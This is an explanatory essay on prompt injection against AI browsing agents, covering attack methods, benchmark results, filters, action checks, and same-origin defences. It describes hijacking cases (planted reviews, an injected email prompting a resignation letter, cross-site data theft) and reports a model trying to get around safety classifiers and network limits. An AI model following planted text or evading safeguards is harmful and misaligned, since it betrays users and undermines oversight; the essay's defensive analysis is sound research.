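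Browsing agents support part of Herd's argument. A user can change the destination from Porto to Braga in four words, with no programming. But someone who plants a review can also use plain language to replace the user's goal, because the model acts on text and many people can supply text.

Developers could protect the wording of the goal and keep it readable, for example by storing the user's request in a file that no web page can alter. The agent could still act on a changed goal, because the model would interpret the request alongside the text of the page.

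Readable reasoning similarly helps only if somebody reads it and notices what is wrong. Do Browser's reason for joining a video meeting was that doing so would improve the summary, and a user who skimmed this might have thought the agent was being thorough.

### Whom the agent serves

Training models to have good values only partly solves the problem. A model that cares about honesty and avoiding harm should refuse to empty a user's bank account, whoever asks. But those values do not determine which of two respectable Porto hotels it should book, because that depends on who gave it the task. A kind, honest agent could therefore serve the wrong person without doing anything it considers wrong.

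The $3 licence poses the same difficulty. Programmers often buy licences, and a conscientious assistant might pay for one if it believed the user would approve. To act correctly, the agent has to know whether the page is genuine and what the user has authorised. It can't learn either from good values alone, though they may make it more careful about finding out, or more reluctant to spend someone else's money when it is unsure.

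Loyalty to the user is also a value that developers can try to train, but a loyal agent still has to recognise its user. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash deleted its own files for a researcher posing as its owner, and greater loyalty to the owner might have made it obey more readily. Loyalty would also be dangerous without other values, because the user might ask the agent to book fifty rooms with stolen cards.

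## Whether a model can learn which instructions to follow

Even a loyal agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from everyone else's. Developers train models to do this, and some recent models do it far better than earlier ones. But there is a serious argument that no amount of training can rule out hijacking.

### Why the weakness may be inherent

The argument starts from an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When someone types "Porto" into a booking site's search box, the site puts that word into a database command that searches for hotels in Porto. If the programmers were careless, a visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to read or change other people's records.

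Programmers have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database uses that text only to fill the blank, so if a visitor types a command into a city search, the database searches for a city by that name instead of running the command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models don't separate commands from data as a database does. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. The user's request and a stranger's hotel review are both part of that sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a rule about which tokens to treat as instructions. Developers can label the review as data or train the model to give it less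 weight, but David C sees these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

Let *f*(*d*) be the chance that an agent follows an outsider's instruction in page text *d*. With a parameterised query, the equivalent chance that a database runs input *d* as a command is zero for every *d*, because of how the database works. Training a model lowers the average of *f*(*d*) over the examples that the developer includes. An attacker can still look for a *d* where *f*(*d*) is high, because no set of examples can cover every way to phrase an instruction.

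OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own browser that month. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, much like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more confident.

### How far the argument goes

The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. The rate could be one in three or one in a million. Human assistants also receive their employer's requests and a stranger's lies in the same language, and some of them fall for scams. Employers still give them company credit cards, because most assistants are careful and the company can limit the card.

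The problem is in one respect harder than the comparison with SQL suggests. A booking site never needs the visitor's text to change the command, whereas a browsing agent is useful because web pages change what it does. If a hotel's page gives the price as €135, the agent in the Porto task should look elsewhere. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts call the risks "a feature not a bug". Even a model that could always identify which words came from the page would have to determine how much they should affect its plan.

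The argument also concerns current model designs. Some processors tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the tags, and a future model might do something similar with text. But unless the design also limited what tagged text could do, the model would still have to learn to respect the tags.

David C accepts that developers can reduce the risk, but advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. This warning draws on the history of SQL injection. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

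### Training a model to resist

One approach is to train models on an order of authority like OpenAI's. Early results were poor. GPT-4o-mini had this kind of training and still started on the attacker's goal in more than half of the WASP tests. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score in tests where users try to override the system or the developer, but those tests cover a different part of the order, and a model could pass them and still follow instructions in a hotel review.

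Developers also train models on attacks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for identifying them and declining to comply, even when they look urgent or official. Under this training, a model can lose reward for carrying out an attacker's task, whereas the reward in WebGym depended only on whether the agent completed its task.

This training requires a supply of attacks, and OpenAI built a model to produce them. The attacker model writes a text to plant, and a simulator shows it how the browsing agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker then revises the text. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding attacks that work, then trains the browsing agent against the successful ones and repeats the cycle.

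In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says its attacker can cause harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies its human testers had missed. Anthropic, by contrast, found that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

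OpenAI gave its updated model to all Atlas users in December 2025. It explained the method in its announcement but did not publish success rates from before and after the update, which would show how much the method helped.

### What training has achieved in browsing agents

Anthropic has published such figures for several of its models. In July 2026, it tested them in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, using 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training. It chose environments where the agent would always see the attack. The attacker had ten attempts per environment, and code in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. The table gives results with the product's safeguards off and with thinking on, which let the model write out its reasoning before acting.

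| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Opus 5 followed planted instructions about an eighth as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models were tested in the same environments with the same software, so this is good evidence that a model can get much better at ignoring such instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the two models differ in many ways.

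General ability does not seem to explain the results. Mythos 5 outperformed Sonnet 5 on many tests of ability but followed instructions it should have ignored about 30 times as often. Thinking did not reliably help either. Opus 4.8 did worse with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

The Opus 5 model alone had a success rate of 3.70% in this test. The Decoder reported a rate of zero, which is for the product with its strongest safeguards on.

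### The Gray Swan competition

Tests show that the weakness is widespread across developers. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several of the companies whose models were targets.

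The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a graphical interface. The last group is closest to browsing. It included booking systems and moderation dashboards with planted text in places such as advertisements and sidebars. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it.

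In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid what had happened. Code checked the action, and an AI judge assessed the reply. The published success rates therefore leave out many hijackings that the user could have noticed. These rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only about a quarter of the harmful actions that Claude Opus 4.5 took also passed the concealment test.

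The attackers had advantages that a stranger on the web would usually lack. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the agent had only one turn, so an attacker could not manipulate it gradually. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate for ordinary use. Most of the models also ran without thinking enabled.

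#### Weaknesses that models share

Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues think this reflects a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions, which fits David C's argument. But the Qwen attacks failed on Opus 4.5, which suggests that training can remove the easier weaknesses. The study found no statistically significant link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). A model's family predicted its resistance better, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute to differences in training.

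#### The benchmark

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. The version Anthropic used in July had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they tended to work on more than one model. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

The chance within fifteen attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. The chance was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the less capable Terra and Luna. The comparison does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

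Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models came first, but the conditions probably did not favour them. Claude ran without additional safeguards against Gray Swan's attacks, while the other companies' models ran in their public versions, which may have included some protection. Opus 4.5 had also come first in the competition itself, where participants did not know which model they were attacking.

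### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. For fifteen attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.969<sup>15</sup>, or about 38%. The reported figure is 20.0%, just over half that.

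Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain the gap. Suppose that attacks never work in 78 of 100 scenarios, and that each attempt works 14.1% of the time in the other 22. The average success rate is still 3.1%. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeds at least once in about 90% of the 22 vulnerable scenarios, or about 20 of the 100. These numbers are invented, and other patterns would also fit. But whenever difficulty varies, the attacker will succeed in fewer scenarios than the formula gives for the average rate, because further attempts add nothing where attacks never work and little where one has already succeeded.

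Anthropic's browser results show this clustering. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent at that rate, at least one would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 48 successes came from 11 scenarios, where Opus 5 gave way in more than four attempts out of ten on average. Opus 4.8 failed at least once in 81 scenarios, compared with about 126 if its attempts had been independent.

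Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in most scenarios, but in a few it was hijacked about half the time. An attacker who happens on one of those few needs only a couple of tries, so the average of 3.70% should not be read as the chance that any given page will hijack the agent.

Clustering also matters less to someone who attacks many people at once. If a million agents each face one attack and the average success rate is 0.93%, the expected number of hijackings is 9,300, no matter how unevenly the risk is spread. The true number would probably be much lower, because attacks on real pages are seldom as well made as the ones in these tests.

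Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on chance, even when the text stays the same. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. A planted text that fails on one visit may therefore work on the next.

Throughout the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Participants could reuse a method that worked, so this does not mean that attacks would eventually have succeeded in every scenario. After about 12,000 attempts, Opus 4.5 had failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

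### Why a rate belongs to its test

When Anthropic first previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that attacks on the agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. It reported a rate of about 1% when it released Opus 4.5 later that year. Together, these figures suggest that the model had become more than 20 times as resistant.

Most of that apparent improvement came from new safeguards and a change in Anthropic's test. The 1% figure, more exactly 1.4%, was measured with the safeguards in place. The new test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment and counted only attacks that the model encountered. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in that test was 13.8% for the older Sonnet 4 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5, so the model itself had improved, but by less than half.

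The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in July 2026 is higher than any of these figures. Anthropic had changed the test again, so the higher figure does not show that Claude had become easier to hijack since 2025.

Even two current tests can rank the same models differently. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, but in the browser they succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 ranked second to Opus 5 on the benchmark in July, and when Anthropic released Mythos 5, it announced that the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test. In the browser, Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. The benchmark covers tools, code and graphical screens, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how well a browsing agent resists attacks.

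The next table gives Opus 5's results on six tests that Anthropic published between July and September. In all six, the model had thinking turned on and no safeguards specific to injection.

| Test | Scenarios | What the rate counts | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | 129 | Each attempt | 3.70% |
| Browser, September | 110 | Each attempt | 2.09% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 28 | Success within fifteen attempts | 2.0% |
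| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 37 | Success within fifteen attempts | 4.8% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, September | 40 | Each attempt | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 40 | Each attempt | 90.93% |

The benchmark figure more than doubled after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Fable 5's rate also rose, from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions because attackers had tailored their methods to those models, which would have made the comparison unfair to them.

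#### When another model answers

The September tests also differ because Anthropic left a fallback on, as it would be for a user. If a request appears to concern hacking or biology, Anthropic's protections against misuse sometimes pass it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. A result reported for one model may therefore come partly from another.

Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released that month, in 29 of 1,100 browser attempts, or 2.64%. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20 of those 29, though it took over in only about 11% of all attempts, and Opus 5 accounted for one more. Fable 5.1 itself handled roughly 920 attempts, of which eight succeeded, a rate of about 0.9%. These rates may overstate the true difference between the models, because the fallback doesn't choose requests at random and may pick out the more dangerous scenarios.

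Fable 5.1 had the lowest failure rate of any Claude model on the benchmark, 1.0% within fifteen attempts. Most of its failures involved operating a graphical screen, where its rate was 4.1%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, so the results for 5.1 are only a rough guide to 5.2. The browser rate fell from 6.04% to 2.64% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

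### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. It is easy to repeat and exposes every model to the same attacks, but a model can become good at resisting familiar attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have defeated defences that blocked every attack in fixed tests.

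Many tests fall between the two. For the September browser test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. The newer models' low attack success rates show that they resist attacks that worked on a predecessor. An attacker who could develop attacks against Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often.

The coding tests show how much the attacker's skill can matter. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios. The earlier version learned from older Claude models and attacked the latest ones without further changes. In September, Gray Swan introduced a version with longer and more varied training and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each.

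| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The fallback affects this comparison too, because every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came when Opus 4.8 was answering. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, while some attacks did succeed when Opus 5 itself was answering.

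Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to match it. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios it attacked. An outsider usually doesn't know which product will read a planted page, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The scenarios were also programming tasks, and Anthropic reports no test of the stronger attacker on browsing agents. When the agent operated a graphical screen, the earlier version of the attacker succeeded in only five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 and two against Fable 5.1.

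Still, if training had taught Opus 5 a general rule against following instructions in outside text, a better attacker should have gained little by changing the wording. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% suggests that, at least in programming tasks, much of the model's resistance depended on the kind of attack it faced. No attack succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself, which is more encouraging, but an attacker trained directly against Fable 5.1 would better test whether it has learned the rule.

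## Limiting what a redirected agent can do

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore an outsider's instructions, so developers also build safeguards around the model. Some keep planted text away from it, and others limit what the agent can do after its goal has changed. Each makes the agent less useful in some way, as the Porto task shows.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it costs |
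|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming pages | The model reading a planted review | Some honest pages become unavailable |
| Check on outgoing actions | An email sending the user's address to a stranger | Delays, and some legitimate actions blocked |
| User confirmation | A payment the user recognises as wrong | Interruptions |
| Site permissions | Typing into a site unrelated to the booking | Tasks that turn out to need another site |
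| Browsing while logged out | Any use of the user's accounts | Email, member prices and saved bookings |
| Fixing the steps before reading any page | A review adding a step of its own | Tasks where the next step depends on the page |

### Filters on incoming pages

A filter can examine each page before the model reads it and block pages that seem to contain instructions aimed at an AI. One example is BrowseSafe, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. Several of its developers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. BrowseSafe scans the raw page instead of a model's summary, which planted text could already have influenced. It splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. The agent then receives a notice without the suspicious text and can try another route.

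Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of attacked pages that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe had a recall of 84.1% and a precision of 97.8%, for an F1 score of 0.904. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863, and its versions typically took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one. BrowseSafe's score fell to 0.788 on attacks in parts of a page that its training had not covered. Across more than 20 detection models, average accuracy fell from 90.2% to 81.2% when pages contained three harmless elements that resembled attacks.

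The researchers had generated the attacks in that test themselves. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published BrowseSafe++, a set of 38,675 attacked pages. Of these, 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent had come across on live websites over the previous year or so. Each attacked page has a copy that is identical except for the attack, so a filter can't score well just by learning which topics malicious pages tend to cover.

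The researchers trained a small new filter on these pairs. It scored 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on two other text versions of the same pages, and wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, scored about 0.92 and wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. The small filter cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

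BrowseSafe++ also gives a reason to check pages for injections in a separate step. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when its only job was to classify it. The models could often recognise the attack but didn't use that ability while working on something else.

#### What happens when the attacker adapts

The researchers then tested an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the new filter. An adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

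| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completed the user's task on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but a persistent attacker usually found wording that it missed, after an average of about 17 attempts instead of 10. This delay may help more on the open web than in the test, because a stranger who plants a review can rarely watch the same agent respond 64 times.

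The filter also blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks as a result. If false alarms were independent, an agent that needed ten clean pages would have at least one blocked about half the time (1 − 0.9307<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.51). False alarms would also far outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, this filter would block about 73 clean pages for every attacked page it caught.

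### Checks on outgoing actions

A check on an agent's outgoing actions can work even if nobody noticed the attack, because it examines what the agent is about to do. Google built such a check into Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. According to 9to5Google, the critic can veto an action, and the planning model then tries again. Repeated failures return control to the user.

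The critic sees a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so planted text cannot influence it directly. However, this also leaves it with less information for judging the action. It should be good at stopping an agent that was asked to book a room from emailing the user's address to a stranger. It would have more trouble with a planted review that steers the agent to a different hotel for €115, because booking that hotel also fits the user's request.

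#### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in Anthropic's browser products, combines both kinds of check. Software probes scan incoming material for injected instructions, and a classifier model blocks actions that look dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on the same 129 browser scenarios it had used to test the models alone, again with ten attempts in each.

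| Model, with thinking on | Scenarios with a successful attack, no safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |

The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the most informative because those models were easy to hijack without auto mode. Auto mode stopped nearly every attack that would otherwise have worked on them.

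Earlier safeguards did much less. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its original protections had lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. In another of the July tests, where agents operated a graphical screen, the incoming probes alone modestly reduced the rate for Opus 4.8, from 7.14% to 5.11%. The outgoing classifier may therefore account for much of auto mode's success in the browser, although Anthropic did not publish browser results for either layer alone.

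### What a zero can support

The Decoder reported the Opus 5 result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A test with no failures is good news, but its size limits what anyone can conclude from it.

Suppose an attacker with ten attempts would succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like the ones tested. The chance of seeing no success in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

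(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n independent test scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. The true rate could be far lower, but this test can't show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

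The 1,290 individual attempts shouldn't be used as *n*, which would give a bound ten times lower, because attempts in the same scenario are not independent. A few scenarios accounted for all the successes against Opus 5 without safeguards. The clean results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 add little evidence, because those models faced the same 129 scenarios. The single success against Opus 4.8 gives an upper bound of about 3.6%, so the test doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode.

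The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic chose these scenarios rather than sampling them at random from the web, and future attackers may use methods the testers did not think of. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding product, which Rehberger says worked 80% of the time. That product does different work from a browser agent, but the report is a reason not to assume that the zero holds for auto mode in general.

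The published browser results don't include a false alarm rate either. A safeguard that blocked every action would also score zero, so a user deciding whether to rely on auto mode would want to know how many legitimate bookings it interrupts.

A model may also work around a safeguard to finish its user's task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it, it found attempts to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. In one case, an early version of the model looked for a way around a classifier that had raised a false alarm. In another, the model tried to reach the web from an isolated environment and failed because the environment didn't have the weakness it tried to exploit. False alarms can thus create a security problem, and the most important limits should not depend on the model's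 cooperation.

### Asking the user and restricting access

Chrome requires the user's approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites, according to *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features with Human Oversight Guardrails*. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found that several simple injections failed because the agent asked the user first. But they cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent requests for approval make them less careful.

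One approach is to predict what data a user would let an agent use. In a May 2026 paper listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that conventional permission systems are inadequate for agents. They studied how people make these decisions, then built a model to predict them. Good predictions would reduce interruptions, but a wrong one could grant access without the user being asked.

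Site permissions restrict where the agent can go. Chrome sets these limits with what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) describes them as two groups of sites, those the agent can only read and those where it can also act. In the Porto task, the agent might be able to read a travel guide but type only into the booking site. A review could then no longer get the agent to enter the user's address on a stranger's website, but it could still influence which room the agent books.

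The difficulty is deciding which sites a task needs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides this, or how well the decision holds up against malicious input. A fixed list of forbidden sites avoids this decision for the sites it covers. Claude in Chrome, for instance, blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks, so users have to do their banking themselves.

Keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts is a less selective restriction. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas in its agent mode, it could see the user's personalised pages only after the user turned on a logged-in setting, which then stayed on. But a logged-out agent can't do some chores people would like to hand over, such as changing an existing booking.

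### Keeping page text from choosing actions

In all the protections described so far, the same model reads pages and chooses actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates those jobs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a protective layer meant to keep the system secure even if the model inside it is compromised.

In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program that lists the steps of the task, before any untrusted text can affect them. Another model reads the untrusted text and extracts facts from it, such as a price, but cannot act. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. It can then block actions such as sending the user's address to a recipient whose name came from a web page.

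A fixed plan is the closest an agent comes to the parameterised query that protects databases. A hotel's page can fill in a blank in the plan, but it can't add a step. The page can still supply false information, such as a room price that leaves out city tax.

Writing the program before the agent reads the page makes the agent less flexible. An agent often learns what to do next from the page, as when a booking site requires customers to confirm an email address before they pay. If the original program has no such step, the agent has to stop or write a new plan using what it has just read, and the page could then influence its actions. The approach therefore suits predictable tasks, such as paying the same bill each month, better than open-ended searches.

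### The same-origin policy

Ordinary browsers already strictly limit what one website can learn from another. The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops a malicious site from reading a person's account balance when their bank's site is open next to it.

An origin has three parts, all of which appear in or follow from a page's address:

*o*(*w*) = (scheme, host name, port)

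The scheme is usually http or https, the host name identifies the site, and the port is a number that identifies the service to contact. A script on one page can read another page's data only if the two pages have the same origin, meaning all three parts match. Two pages on the hotel's site normally have the same origin, while a hotel page and a bank page do not.

A browsing agent can carry information across this boundary without breaking the browser's rule. It reads the bank's page as the user would, keeps the text in its context, and may later type some of it into another site. The browser treats this as a user filling in a form. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, recommends extending the rule to agents. It does not name the products tested because the vendors had declined to coordinate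 disclosure.

#### The University of Washington test

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven named products in January and February 2026, one of them in two modes. They built simple websites and recorded what each agent read and did. Some test pages contained a frame, a window that shows a page from elsewhere. Many advertisements are displayed in frames.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked |
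|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only by switching to agent mode |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
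| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The risk is greatest when an agent can both read across sites and act, because it can then pass on what it has read. The first four products in the table could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft on one of them, Atlas in agent mode. A page obtained content from a different site that it had embedded, and an embedded page also obtained content from the main page.

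The researchers did not find an injection that worked on Chrome, Claude or Comet, though they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones. They argue that only the agent's resistance to injection prevented an attack. An ordinary browser stops a malicious page from reading the bank's data, however persuasive the page's text is, but in these four products that protection depended on the model's ability to ignore the text.

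Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their chat histories, without any prompt injection. An agent could therefore take a false phone number from a fake bank site and later give it to a user who asks about the real bank.

The test recorded what agents did, which may be less than their software allows, since a model can decline to take an action. The results are about ten months old, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among those tested, partly funded the research through gifts.

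#### Restoring the policy for agents

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a remedy called SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent summarizes a bank statement, the summary inherits the bank's label. Before the agent types into a site, SOPGuard compares the labels with that site's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

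The researchers first measured the problem on five agentic browsers and six models. Their benchmark pairs ten kinds of page that hold private data with five kinds that might receive it. The browsers moved data across sites without authorisation, under attack and by accident. In an accidental case, a user might ask the agent to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. If the page also displays a frame from another site, the agent may include the frame's private contents in the summary.

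After the team added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the violation rate fell to zero. The browser took 2.07% to 5.79% longer to run, and the team found no significant loss in its ability to complete tasks.

The zero partly follows from how Wang and colleagues define a violation. Data may cross between sites if the user approves, so when every crossing requires approval, none counts as unauthorised. The result shows that SOPGuard reliably intercepted the transfers in the benchmark, but it does not measure how often a tired user would approve a harmful one. Users could also face many approval requests, because many ordinary tasks move data between sites, such as copying a flight's arrival time into a hotel's booking form. The policy controls only movement between sites, so it would not stop a planted review from changing which hotel the agent books on the same site.

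### Whether these browsers are ready for the public

Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." Kohlbrenner thinks even fairly knowledgeable users should not trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank logins. The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner attributes the early releases to competitive pressure and calls the loss of the same-origin policy's protection a big step back.

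Google accepts that prompt injection remains an open problem, but argues for releasing agents with several layers of defence. These include fixed rules and models that make judgements, and Google says that together they should make attacks "difficult and costly". Anthropic likewise argues that auto mode is strong because an attack has to get past both the incoming and the outgoing check.

A second layer of defense adds more protection when it fails on different attacks from the first. If a filter and an action check each miss 5% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If the same attacks defeat both, 5% still get through. Anthropic designed its two layers to fail independently, but its browser test can't confirm that they do because Anthropic reported only their combined effect.

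The vendors and the researchers disagree partly about what to compare agents with. The vendors compare a protected agent with an unprotected one, and by that measure Anthropic's results are impressive. The researchers compare agents with ordinary browsers, where a fixed rule protects the bank's page. By their measure, an upper bound of 2.3% on a set of chosen scenarios is still far too high for software that can move someone's savings.

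The Washington test came before Anthropic's July results, so it can't show how safe the newest products are. But the researchers' main objection, that the protection depends on models' judgement, still applies despite those results. Their advice seems right for an agent that works unsupervised with access to email or money, but too strict for one that compares hotels while logged out, where the worst likely outcome is a bad recommendation. Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky product in the test but also the most limited, and it could not have booked the room in Porto.

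### When the user's own goal is harmful

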